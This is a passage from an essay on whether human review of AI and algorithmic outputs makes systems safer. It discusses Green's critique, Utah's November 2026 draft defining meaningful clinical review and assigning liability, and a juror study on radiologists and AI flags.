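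His second claim, which follows from the first, is that human oversight can make a faulty system more acceptable without making it safer. If critics object that a sentencing algorithm is inaccurate, the court can reply that the judge makes the final decision. The objection then loses much of its force, although the algorithm is no better. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing partly on these grounds. If the judge then follows a bad score, the judge takes the blame, and the people who built or bought the system largely escape it.

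A version of this criticism applies to the FDA's letter. The letter requires a person at Purolea to clear whatever an AI agent produces, but sets no standard for the agent and places no duty on its developer. The firm could have an untrained employee sign off on every document and still not know about validation.

One reply to Green is that the evidence on reviewers is less bleak than his summary. He cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Review has also worked well when reviewers had something reliable to compare the output with, as with software that turns speech into clinical notes. Most of the systems Green discusses predict what a person will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a reviewer can't look up like a legal citation or a line on a data sheet. His objection is therefore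 stronger against having people review forecasts than against having them check facts.

Legislators can also define meaningful review. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tried to do so in a draft law of November 24, 2026, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes. A licensed provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reached that patient, with the authority to change or reject it. The draft lists five things that would not count:

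- reviewing some outputs and letting the rest through
- reviewing an output once the patient already has it
- making sure that the software worked or the paperwork was filled in, and nothing more
- treating a clinician's silence as approval
- review by someone who is overloaded, rushed or short of information

By this definition, the second and final stages of the Nolla pilot include no meaningful review. The draft would allow such systems only under a special agreement with the state, which seems more honest than calling a monthly sample "human oversight". The last item on the list is the most ambitious, because it would disqualify a qualified reviewer who is too busy. It would also be the hardest to enforce, because the draft, as Nonalgorithmic describes it, doesn't specify how many outputs are too many. The definition also wouldn't require evidence that the reviewer finds errors.

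The draft also addresses Green's worry about blame. For systems that act before a clinician reviews the output, it would treat whoever controls the system, including the developer, as a health care provider. Patients could sue these parties for malpractice and recover the full amount from any one of them. When a clinician acts on a wrong output, the law would presume that the clinician met the standard of care if the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could overturn that presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer.

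Defenders of required review can also argue that a named person has a reason to be careful. The fine in *Mata v. Avianca* gave other lawyers such a reason, although the number of later cases suggests that not all of them took more care. Liability can also lead reviewers to make worse decisions. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed.

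| What the participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% |
| AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI had flagged it, and half of its flags were false alarms | 48.8% |

A radiologist who expects to face such a jury has a reason to go along with the AI's flags even when they look wrong. Telling jurors the false alarm rate removed the effect, which is another reason to measure and publish error rates. In a second study, about 75% of jurors sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, and 53% sided against one who had also read it beforehand. Forming a view before seeing the flag may therefore make a radiologist safer in court, whether or not it improves the diagnosis.

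Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a high-stakes decision, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public reviewed and approved the case. He does not want to abolish human oversight and let algorithms decide alone. Utah's pilots meet part of this standard, since companies must produce evidence before physicians reduce their oversight. But the state agreed to the Doctronic pilot without consulting its medical board, which falls far short of public approval. It did better with Nolla, which met the board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

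Approval of this kind takes time, and the delay can harm patients. According to Nolla's own figures, which KDXU reports, the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days, and 11 counties don't have one. For patients in Utah, the alternative to an AI prescription with limited review may be two months without treatment, so anyone deciding whether to approve a system should compare it with the care people currently get. That argument is much weaker for the spill procedure, because the chemical store can keep using its old procedure while the chemist checks the new one.
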